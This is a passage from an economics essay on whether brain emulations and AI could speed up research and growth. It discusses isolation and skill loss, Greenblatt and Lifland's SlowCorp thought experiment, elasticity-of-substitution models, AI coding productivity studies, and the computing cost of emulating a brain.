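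The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, everyone tries to learn a skill from the best practitioner. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. A large population has enough learners for someone to surpass the teacher nearly every time. A small one often doesn't, so the skill declines. In symbols:

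change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β measures how much learners vary. The skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 9 times β, that takes about 4,600 people, close to common estimates of Tasmania's population. For a harder skill, with α at 10 times β, it takes about 12,400. Under these assumptions, a small population could keep its simple skills while losing its difficult ones.

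Critics doubt both Henrich's account of Tasmania and his general claim that larger populations sustain more complex technology. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because other food was a better use of their time, in which case they lost nothing they needed. The anthropologist Dwight Read examined data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania in 2012 and concluded that population size doesn't predict how complex a people's tools are. Mark Collard and other archaeologists have tested other explanations, such as how risky it is to make a living in a place and how often people move. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, however, found in 2010 that larger populations in Oceania did have more complex technology. Tasmania is a single case with an incomplete archaeological record, so it can illustrate Henrich's model but not prove it.

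For emulations, the dispute matters less than the mechanism. In Henrich's model, skills decline because teaching is imperfect, but copying an emulation passes on a skill exactly. That makes α zero, and the formula gives a minimum population of 0.56, less than one person. A community of emulations could not lose a skill as long as it kept its backups and could still run them. It would still need ordinary teaching whenever a different person had to learn the skill, and it could still fail to discover anything new.

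The economist Michael Kremer applied a related idea to whole continents in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people, as in Karnofsky's loop, then larger isolated regions should end up more densely populated. The same rise in sea level had separated several regions by about 10,000 BC. By 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4, and Australia about 0.03. The isolated population of Flinders Island, a small island off Tasmania, died out.

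The order fits Kremer's theory, but there are only a handful of regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame. Europe, Asia and Africa were also cut off from the Americas, and this did their technology no obvious harm. Isolation seems to matter much less to a large and varied group. The time chamber holds only two people, whereas a data centre might hold millions of emulations. However, a million copies of one person may count as a small population for producing ideas.

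### When contact does harm

More contact isn't always better. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six to play a computer game about inventing a remedy for a virus. Each player had 72 tries at mixing three ingredients, starting from a set of six, and the game scored each mixture. Two of the 56 mixtures possible at the start also produced a new ingredient, and each new ingredient opened a different line of discoveries. After three steps along both lines, players could go further only by combining them.

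After each round, players in twelve of the groups saw everything the other five members of their group had tried. In the other twelve groups, the players were split into pairs. Each pair worked alone for the first 36 rounds, and after that players took turns making short visits to other pairs.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first line | 50% | 92% |
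| Completed the second line | 33% | 67% |
| Completed both | 0% | 58% |

The connected groups did better at the start. Players copied a good discovery within two rounds almost 70% of the time, so the whole group soon followed the same line. They then had no reason to try the other line, which paid less at first. On average, they found their best remedy by round 35 and made no progress after that. The pairs improved more slowly, but they often followed different lines and so had different discoveries to share when they met. Contact didn't help when all three pairs had chosen the same line.

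The designers built the remedy game so that progress required combining two lines, and not every problem is like that. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite result, that better-connected groups did better, in a game where players searched a map for the best spot and could jump anywhere at any time. The remedy game also lasted well under an hour, and players could learn anyone's discovery by clicking on it. Derex and Boyd point out that in real life, small isolated groups lose skills and invent less, so they expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best. *Divide and conquer*, a later modelling paper by Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), reaches that conclusion for populations divided into groups.

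Managers of emulations could use this result more easily than managers of people. They could split researchers into separate teams, let each team work for ten years of its own time, and bring the teams together after ten days of calendar time. Copies of one scientist would be the most likely to follow the same line of research, so they would have the most to gain from separation, though they might still all make the same choices while apart. The American and German camps also went separate ways after 1914, but the figures on papers only compare one field with another, so they don't show whether science as a whole gained from the camps' different ideas after 1926.

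### A closed laboratory with everything it needed

Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where American, British and refugee scientists designed the first atomic bombs, was closed to the public but well funded. Censors read the mail, families shared a single postal address, and staff could not publish their work or discuss it with colleagues elsewhere. The laboratory opened in the spring of 1943, and the first test bomb exploded a little over two years later, in July 1945.

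The laboratory had thousands of staff by the end, including many of the best physicists alive. It borrowed particle accelerators from universities, and enormous factories in Tennessee and Washington State made its uranium and plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him to allow regular meetings where scientific staff could hear about and criticise one another's work. Outside experts such as Bohr and the mathematician John von Neumann also visited.

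The worst setback at Los Alamos came from a material, not from a lack of ideas. The scientists had planned a simple bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another. In the spring of 1944, they received the first samples made in a reactor, and Emilio Segrè's group found that atoms in this plutonium split by themselves too often, so such a bomb would fizzle. The laboratory dropped the design that summer and reorganised around a much harder one. Faster thinkers might have suspected the problem sooner, but they would still have had to wait for a reactor to make enough plutonium to measure. After that, they could have designed the replacement much faster than people did.

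Los Alamos is only one case, and historians remember it because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about isolated groups in general. It also had a clear goal, almost unlimited money and recent discoveries to draw on, and most research has none of these. But it does show that a group closed to the outside world can do difficult science quickly for at least two years if it includes its own critics and gets regular deliveries.

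### Four problems with one name

"Isolation" can mean having few people, hearing no new ideas from outside, having nobody to point out mistakes, or lacking equipment. The time chamber imposes all four at once, so we can't tell from it which one does the harm, but the real cases separate them at least roughly.

| | Few people | Few new outside ideas | Few critics | Poor access to equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
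| Time chamber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scientists after 1914 | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Los Alamos | No | Partly | No | No |
| One fast emulation among people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Many fast copies of one person | In effect, yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fast community of many different people | No | Yes, but it makes its own | No | Partly |

A small number of minds is the easiest problem to fix, provided that enough different people agree to a brain scan. Copies tend to think alike, so a million emulations of only a few dozen people might still form a narrow research community. Training copies differently would help, since after twenty years in separate fields they would no longer think quite alike.

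Criticism is the least well measured of the four. The scientists of 1914 still had critics in their own countries, and in the remedy game the computer scored every attempt, so nobody needed a critic. Gwern's claim that isolated researchers waste months on bad ideas is plausible, but none of this evidence measures the waste. To reduce such waste, an emulation's owner could restore a copy saved before a project began and ask it to review the results. The copy would have no stake in the work and would not already be convinced of the idea, but it would share most of the original's blind spots.

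Human critics would be of little use to a fast group because they would take too long to answer and couldn't keep up with the reading. An emulation running at 365 times human speed could write a year's worth of papers in a day, and a person might need weeks to read them properly. If people insisted on checking everything, the group could advance only as fast as they could read. Otherwise, it might spend decades of its own time getting better at problems it had set itself, without finding out whether anyone outside could use the answers.

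Fast colleagues can't make up for slow equipment. Emulations would have access to the world's laboratories, which puts them well ahead of anyone in the chamber, but each experiment would seem to them to take 365 times as long. In this respect they would be worse off than the scientists of 1914, who worked at the same speed as their instruments. Research done entirely on computers would avoid this problem.

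### A firm with one week to work

Research on AI comes close to that exception. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland proposed a thought experiment that reverses the comparison. Most people find it hard to guess what researchers could do with far more time, but it may be easier to imagine what they would fail to do with far less. The thought experiment is about AI systems doing AI research, but the same reasoning would apply to emulations.

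It compares three imaginary companies. All three use the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by one H100, an Nvidia chip for training and running AI.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Average for a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's 100 best |
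| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 artificial researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. To estimate how much it would gain, Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, compares NormalCorp, which has a year to work, with SlowCorp, which has a week and fewer staff. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If cutting time and staff slows progress that much, he argues, adding them should speed it up by at least as much. He puts AutomatedCorp's gain at about 20 times.

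Large teams duplicate work, so Greenblatt cuts SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but raises AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold, and treats each change as altering useful labour by a factor of about three. The difference in time multiplies this by 50, so each company's useful labour differs from NormalCorp's by a factor of roughly 150 to 160, before counting the quality of its staff.

The argument depends on the gain and the loss being about equal, which is true only in a special case. Suppose research needs labour and computing in equal measure, and the standard formula for combining two inputs applies.

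| Elasticity of substitution | SlowCorp achieves | AutomatedCorp achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/78 as much as NormalCorp | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 1/12 as much | 13 times as much |
| 2 | 1/3.4 as much | 47 times as much |

Greenblatt's guess for SlowCorp matches the middle row, where his conclusion follows. But someone who thinks computing is a bottleneck can agree that SlowCorp would do terribly, even worse than he thinks, and still expect AutomatedCorp to be only twice as productive. Greenblatt and Lifland consider this objection, using the example of a wheat farm that would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

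They give two replies. The first is that AI researchers in 2025 used more than ten million times as much computing as in 2012, and the extra computing kept helping, so there is no sign that the two inputs have to match within a narrow range. The second is a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and have only average researchers. These aliens could argue in the same way that faster minds would hardly help them, and they would be wrong. Unless we know something special about human speed, we should not assume that the benefits of faster thinking stop there.

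The reply about the aliens works against anyone who thinks human speed just happens to be the most useful, but less well against someone with a reason to think computing is scarce now. It also partly assumes its conclusion, since we know the aliens would be wrong only if human researchers do get much more from the same computers.

Readers who commented on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a more practical problem. AI companies have built their methods around the staff and chips they have. With 625,000 chips per researcher and only a week to use them, SlowCorp could not finish a normal training run. It would struggle mainly because it was unprepared. A company that had always worked that way would have faster training runs and far more automation, so SlowCorp's failure overstates the value of time. AutomatedCorp would not be held back to the same degree,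 because it would have decades to adapt to its own shortage.

Another reader argued that the number of experiments at close to full size matters most. Ideas that look promising on small AI models often fail on large ones, and researchers may be unable to learn anything about reasoning or the use of software tools from models as weak as those of 2019. AutomatedCorp's one chip per researcher is far more powerful than the equipment behind the best-known AI result of 2012, but that would not help if the important questions arise only at a larger scale. Greenblatt replied that the company could choose a smaller size for its final system and run many experiments close to that size, giving up a few years' worth of progress in exchange for much faster research. Neither side had measurements to settle the disagreement.

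The post also assumes away some difficulties of isolation. It stipulates that the artificial researchers are varied enough not to miss the best ideas. When a reader pointed out that deliveries and data from outside would seem 50 times slower to AutomatedCorp, Greenblatt replied that such delays probably matter little to AI progress over a year. Another reader warned that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even under a harsh penalty for large teams, having 50 times as many workers would contribute a factor of about 5, in addition to the factor of 50 from speed.

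Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines two of the same limits, the fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system. It accepts that both would slow progress, but estimates that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would allow progress to accelerate even without more chips. If that is right, a fast and closed community could achieve a great deal in this field, where the experiments run on the same kind of machine as the researchers, an advantage that a fast community of cell biologists would lack.

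## Which inputs would hold growth back

Outside AI research, most work needs laboratories, factories, energy, land, legal permission or waiting, none of which abundant thinking directly supplies. The growth that emulations could bring therefore depends on how well thinking can substitute for these inputs when they are scarce. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and much of the disagreement between the niche view and the growth view is about its value.

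### Half the tasks, 365 times faster

Suppose an economy's work divides into two halves that count equally. Fast minds make one half 365 times as productive and leave the other half unchanged. The standard formula then multiplies output by:

(0.5 × 365^r + 0.5)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two halves. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking, and output rises to 2.0 times its original level. As σ approaches 1, the value in Hanson's model, the multiple approaches the square root of 365, or about 19. Economists who agree about what emulations can do could therefore still differ almost tenfold in their estimates of output because they assume different values of σ.

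These figures assume that the number of workers in each half stays the same. But the fast half would need far fewer people, and the rest could move to the slow half.

| Elasticity | 365 times faster, nobody moves | 365 times faster, workers move | Unlimited speed, nobody moves | Unlimited speed, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
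| 1 | 19 | 19 | No limit | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited speed, moving workers from the fast tasks to the slow ones raises the ceiling from 2 to 4, because twice as many people then do the slow tasks. With an elasticity of 1, allowing workers to move makes no difference. The fast tasks still earn half of all income however cheap the work becomes, so workers have no reason to leave them.

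Moving workers into the slow half helps only if it is short of labour. Retrained programmers can help where nurses or electricians are scarce, but not where the delay comes from waiting for cells to grow.

### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He points out that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the links, so the large gains will come late. The Conversable Economist post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, draws the same conclusion, while accepting that AI itself will keep improving very fast.

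Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this idea in a 2019 paper on automation. In their model, output requires many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. Each remaining task then gets more labour, while each automated task gets fewer machines because the stock of machines has to cover more tasks. Spending also shifts towards whatever improves slowly, an effect that economists name after William Baumol. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains that these forces can hold growth steady through decades of automation, much as in the history of rich countries. But the same model allows growth to explode if AI takes over every task in making both goods and ideas.

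Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the weak links. They ask what would happen if some tasks suddenly cost nothing while everything else stayed as it was. If *s* is the share of output that now goes to those tasks:

output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then consider all work that people could do from home on a computer, which they take to be about a third of output. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making this work free and unlimited would raise output by a little under a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

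In this exercise, the displaced workers stay idle. If they instead move into the remaining human jobs, and that third of output represents half of all labour, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 is about 48%, which is still small for an economy in which all office work has become free.

Those gains are level effects. To study growth, Jones and Tonetti let research improve machines, let cheaper machines take over more tasks, and let the extra output pay for more research. In the slow version of their model, machines throughout the economy improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, which is their estimate for American private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the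 computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model has stopped applying.

Even in the slow version, growth eventually departs from ordinary rates. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth settles near 19% a year, though this takes a very long time. If people always keep some tasks, growth falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

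The weakest part of this work is its measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. When they assume the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the gap of 3.6 points shrinks to 0.1, so the history behind the slow version depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers.

The results have also changed between drafts. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest case. Bayesian Investor still finds this too slow and expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is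 willing to imagine.

### How well economists know the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for choosing 0.3. The first is that a review of many studies on how easily machines and labour replace each other found an average of 0.3. They also cite newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The second is that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted their spending towards it as it got cheaper, and its share would have risen.

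Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a different review, which found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. In the example with two equal halves and nobody moving, output would rise by a factor of 1.8 to 10 across that range. The evidence is therefore consistent with either a modest gain or a very large one.

All these studies cover ordinary changes in wages and equipment prices. No economist has seen an input become hundreds of times as plentiful within a few years, and the elasticity may be different for a change that large. The studies also compare labour with machines, whereas an economy full of emulations would run short of energy, land and time.

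Jones and Tonetti add that the published elasticity figures are too high for their purpose, because firms respond to expensive labour partly by handing whole tasks to machines. The elasticity between tasks must therefore be lower. But firms would also hand whole tasks to emulations, so the higher figures may be the better guide to the long run.

### Faster coding, slower software

AI coding tools provide a partial test, because they have greatly sped up one stage of digital work in a few years. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They counted commits, the batches of changes that programmers save as they work. Tools that suggest the next few lines raised commits by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work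 on their own brought it to 180%.

Much less of this reached users. LeadDev, a trade publication, reported that lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues check before accepting) by 65%, and software releases by only 20%. Other accounts of the same research put the rise in releases at 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no rise in total use.

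Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the figure Jones and Tonetti chose. At that elasticity, if coding and all other work on software count equally, a 180% rise in coding would raise output by about 24%, and unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company for over two years. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their monthly completed pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. It estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, adjusting for changes in output among colleagues whose use had not changed.

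The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing until it had doubled after roughly nine months of use. Little of this came from inflating the number of pull requests, since the extra ones were larger than before and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

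This looks like a weak link, but the company then got around it by letting machines do much of the checking. So far that seems to have done no visible harm, as developers did not have to undo more changes than before. That measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands. He and colleagues also warn that developers chose for themselves when to start using AI, and that the company was unusually well suited to it, with no limit on spending on the tools. They treat the gain as closer to an upper bound than an average.

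Both studies cover people who had only a few years, and sometimes only months, to rearrange their work. The elasticity of 0.25 is probably too low over a longer period, when firms can retrain staff as reviewers or automate the review.

Current AI is also an imperfect stand-in for emulations. The tools in these studies took over some of a programmer's steps and left the rest to the same number of people. An emulated programmer could do every step, and copies of experienced colleagues could review the code, test it and plan the next release. These copies would also know the company's older systems as well as their originals did, whereas AI barely raised output in the company's old code. A bottleneck in human review is therefore weak evidence that emulations would fail to speed up growth.

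The lack of any rise in app use is more relevant. Human customers have limited time for software each day, and emulating programmers would not give them more. Emulations could also be customers, but they would mostly want tools for their own work.

### A worker who can do every job

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a building during renovation, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. These are reasonable weak links for specialised AI, but an emulated night nurse would know how to calm a confused patient, and an emulated electrician would know how to rewire a building. With good enough robot bodies, emulations could do everything on the list except perhaps sport, where audiences want to watch people.

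Emulation therefore corresponds to the case in Jones and Tonetti's model where machines take over every task and growth explodes. It also undermines their reason for expecting a slow start, which is that machines take over tasks one at a time and the hardest tasks limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu show that when the elasticity is low, most of the gain from automation comes from the last few tasks. If emulations became cheaper than people in most jobs at about the same time, as Hanson expects, they would take over the last tasks soon after the first.

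Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), as Hanson does in *The Age of Em*, that once human labour no longer limits output, the economy could grow as fast as it can build computers and robots. They expect that to be 20% to 30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computer chips (Moore's law). Their estimate is about ten times today's growth but well below Hanson's 45%. It assumes that energy, power grids, cooling and the limits of chip-making don't hold growth back.

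The need for robot bodies would tighten these limits. An emulated accountant could run 365 times as fast as a person, but a robot nurse has to move at the patient's pace, and no robot arm can lay bricks hundreds of times as fast as a bricklayer. In physical work, emulations would mostly add more workers rather than faster ones, and each would need a body. Full automation may therefore raise output less than the formulas that assume unlimited speed imply. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds only nine times the present input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even if machines can do every task.

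### Machines, energy and land

Factories would have to multiply quickly for growth to reach 30% a year, the threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu use for explosive growth. They point to China, whose economy grew by around 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would need twice that best rate, but AI could help to plan and build the factories. They think this is feasible, and find that delays of a few years between buying equipment and using it would slow growth only a little at such rates. However, China was copying machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, so its record may make explosive growth look more feasible than it is.

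Energy and land leave room for a good deal of expansion. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand a little under a hundredfold. Faster growth would use up this room sooner. These limits assume that nobody learns to use land or energy more efficiently.

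| Room to expand | Growth of 30% a year | Output doubles every 18 months | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 18 years | 10 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 times | 26 years | 15 years | 10 months |

Growth could still speed up under these limits, but it could not stay fast for long on Earth. In Hanson's most extreme forecast, output would outgrow the available land within a year unless people and emulations used the land better. Long before land ran out, its price would rise and builders would start to use it more sparingly.

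How much that scarcity would slow growth depends again on an elasticity of substitution, here between land and everything else. In Hanson's 2001 model, land and other fixed inputs account for 23% of output. Even if people and emulations could multiply everything else without limit, output could never rise above 4.3 times its starting level with an elasticity of 0.5. The ceiling would be about 31 times with 0.7 and more than 500,000 times with 0.9. At Hanson's value of 1, there is no ceiling, so his model excludes the most serious version of this objection by assumption. Better technology could, however, raise any of these ceilings by getting more out of the same land.

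Research could offset the shortage as long as Karnofsky's loop kept accelerating, which requires the return on research effort, λ divided by β, to exceed land's share of output (0.23, or 23%). Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for the American economy, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others of whether ideas are getting harder to find. That is only slightly above the threshold, and the loop would stop accelerating if land's share rose above 32% as land became scarcer.

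Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the risk of an unforeseen bottleneck. Economic growth has become about thirty times faster since early farming, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settle on a lower figure because labour and capital together now seem to matter much more to output than any fixed input. The rule is applied to only one past event, so it can't support much confidence either way.

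Time is harder to expand than land or energy. Investors could save time by paying for several versions of the next experiment before the current one finishes, then discarding those that turn out to be unnecessary. But this would not help much with a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

### Laws and preferences

Some inputs might stay scarce because people want them to. Governments could limit the number of emulations or ban them from certain work, such as judging court cases or treating patients without supervision. Customers might also insist on human teachers and therapists. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, but people still pay to watch human tournaments.

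The effect on output depends on how much work people keep. This table shows the factor by which output could rise if every other task became free. The lower figure in each range assumes nobody changes jobs, and the higher assumes the whole workforce moves into the jobs reserved for people and does them equally well.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
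|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 to 72 | 20 to 400 | 1,100 to 22,000 |
| 10% | 2.7 to 27 | 10 to 100 | 220 to 2,200 |
| 25% | 1.8 to 7.2 | 4 to 16 | 25 to 100 |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a reserved share of 5% to 10% and an elasticity of about 0.7 realistic for consumers' tastes, which would let output rise more than a thousandfold. They use the version in which everyone moves into the reserved jobs. This is generous, because those jobs would then employ ten to twenty times as many people, including many ill-suited to work such as therapy. Output would also run into the limits on land and energy before it reached the largest figures in the table.

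Customers might be more willing to accept an emulation than an ordinary AI. A patient who trusts her therapist might also trust a copy of him with the same memories and manner, or she might find the idea repellent. Nobody knows how patients would react, because none has ever been offered such a copy.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that governments would find it hard to use regulation to hold back a technology that could multiply output many times. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of some industrial machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, than nuclear power, which strict rules have held back in many countries.

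The English laws were meant to keep a technology at home, not to suppress it, so their failure is weak evidence about how a ban that most governments want would fare. Emulation might also be easier to control than AI, because it would start with a scan of a particular person, and courts already have rules about consent and the treatment of bodies. But once someone had made an emulation, its file could be sent abroad as easily as any other, and one willing country with enough computers could run millions of copies.

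### Weighing the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth. For each, they give a rough chance that it would keep growth below 30% a year, assuming AI can replace human workers in most or all tasks.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Scarce inputs such as land, energy and capital | 10–33% |
| Slow automation of the hardest tasks | 10–33% |
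| AI that doesn't reliably do what its users want | 10–33% |
| Statistics that fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| A preference for human-made goods and services | 1–10% |
| The failure of past inventions to speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

If these objections were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century, given such AI, higher, at 33% to 66%, because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If large numbers of capable minds can get around one bottleneck, they can probably get around others. Several of the objections also depend on the same low elasticity.

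The percentages are the two researchers' own judgements rather than calculated results, and some would need adjusting for emulations. Slow automation would be less of a worry, since an emulation could do the hardest human tasks as soon as it could do the easy ones. Employers would know roughly what to expect from a copy of a reliable colleague, although a copy could refuse to work or resent its position. Regulation and scarce inputs would matter as much as they do for AI.

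Growth could also miss the 30% threshold and still be far faster than anything in the past. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising ten-thousandfold over eighty years, or about 12% a year, which they don't count as explosive.

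## What an emulation would cost, and which machines it would compete with

Forecasts of growth from copying emulations assume that employers would want the copies. Employers would hire emulations widely only if an emulation cost less than a person and no more than any other machine that could do the same job.

### The price at which workers multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap a digital worker would have to be for the economy to grow by 30% a year without any technical progress. In their model, the economy saves a fixed share of its output and spends the savings on digital workers and ordinary capital. The new workers and machines raise output, which pays for more of both, and growth settles at a steady rate. With American figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, growth exceeds 30% a year if:

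c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of a digital worker who does as much as an average person, and s is the share of output that the economy saves. The exponent comes from the 70% weight that the model gives to labour. Rearranging the formula gives the growth rate at any price:

yearly growth = 30% × s × (150,000 ÷ c)^0.7

To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu use the price of an H100 chip, about $30,000, and assume it uses another $30,000 of energy over three years. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and a year of that much computing costs about $15,000. At that cost, the economy has to save only 20% of its output to grow by 30% a year, and Western countries have often saved that much. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second raises the cost to about $150,000. To grow that fast, the economy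 would then have to save everything it produced, so Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices.

Prices in 2026 are only a little lower. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, which brings the two estimates down to about $11,000 and $110,000 a year. The economy would have to save 16% of its output at the lower estimate and 80% at the higher one.

The calculation understates the cost of a worker because it includes only one year of computing but counts the worker as permanent. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip lasts three years, and three years of computing would cost about $45,000 at their prices. The economy would then need to save about 43% of its output, and more to replace worn-out chips. They also leave out robot bodies, at around $100,000 for an industrial robot, and any rise in chip prices as demand grew. When they wrote, all the world's computing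 hardware could have run at most about 100 million such workers, fewer than the American workforce.

But they expect the price of computing to keep falling, by half about every two and a half years. Over ten years, that would cut the cost of a digital worker to one sixteenth, which would more than make up for the missing years of computing.

### Matching a brain and copying one

Carlsmith's figures are for doing what a brain does by any efficient method. An emulation has to copy the brain's own method and track every connection, which takes far more computing. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* includes a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five electrically connected sections. Running a human brain at ordinary speed in that model takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 14,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. The H100's fastest circuits are also unsuited to this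 work, so an emulation would need more than 200,000 of these chips.

A 2026 essay on emulation and AI safety considers how to reduce the hardware an emulation needs. The simplest method updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although most neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives removes most of the arithmetic. Memory then becomes the constraint, because the chips still have to hold the state of some 170 trillion synapses. The essay estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs, with 20,000 as its central figure.

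These numbers are rough, and many were produced with the help of an AI model. They may also be too low. The essay puts the information at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill between 37,500 and 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the central figure assumes that engineers can store it more compactly. Even at that figure, an emulation would be enormously expensive.

| Computing for one mind | Cost of one year | Saving needed for 30% growth | Growth if the economy saves 20% |
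|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu's price | $15,000 | 20% | 30% |
| 10^16 operations a second, same price | $150,000 | 100% | 6% |
| 10^15 operations a second, 2026 rent | $11,000 | 16% | 37% |
| 10^16 operations a second, 2026 rent | $110,000 | 80% | 7.5% |
| Detailed emulation on 20,000 H100s, 2026 rent | $350 million | Impossible | 0.03% |

Running the detailed emulation costs $40,000 an hour. The essay estimates that the same chips could run it up to five times as fast as a person. At that top speed, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work.

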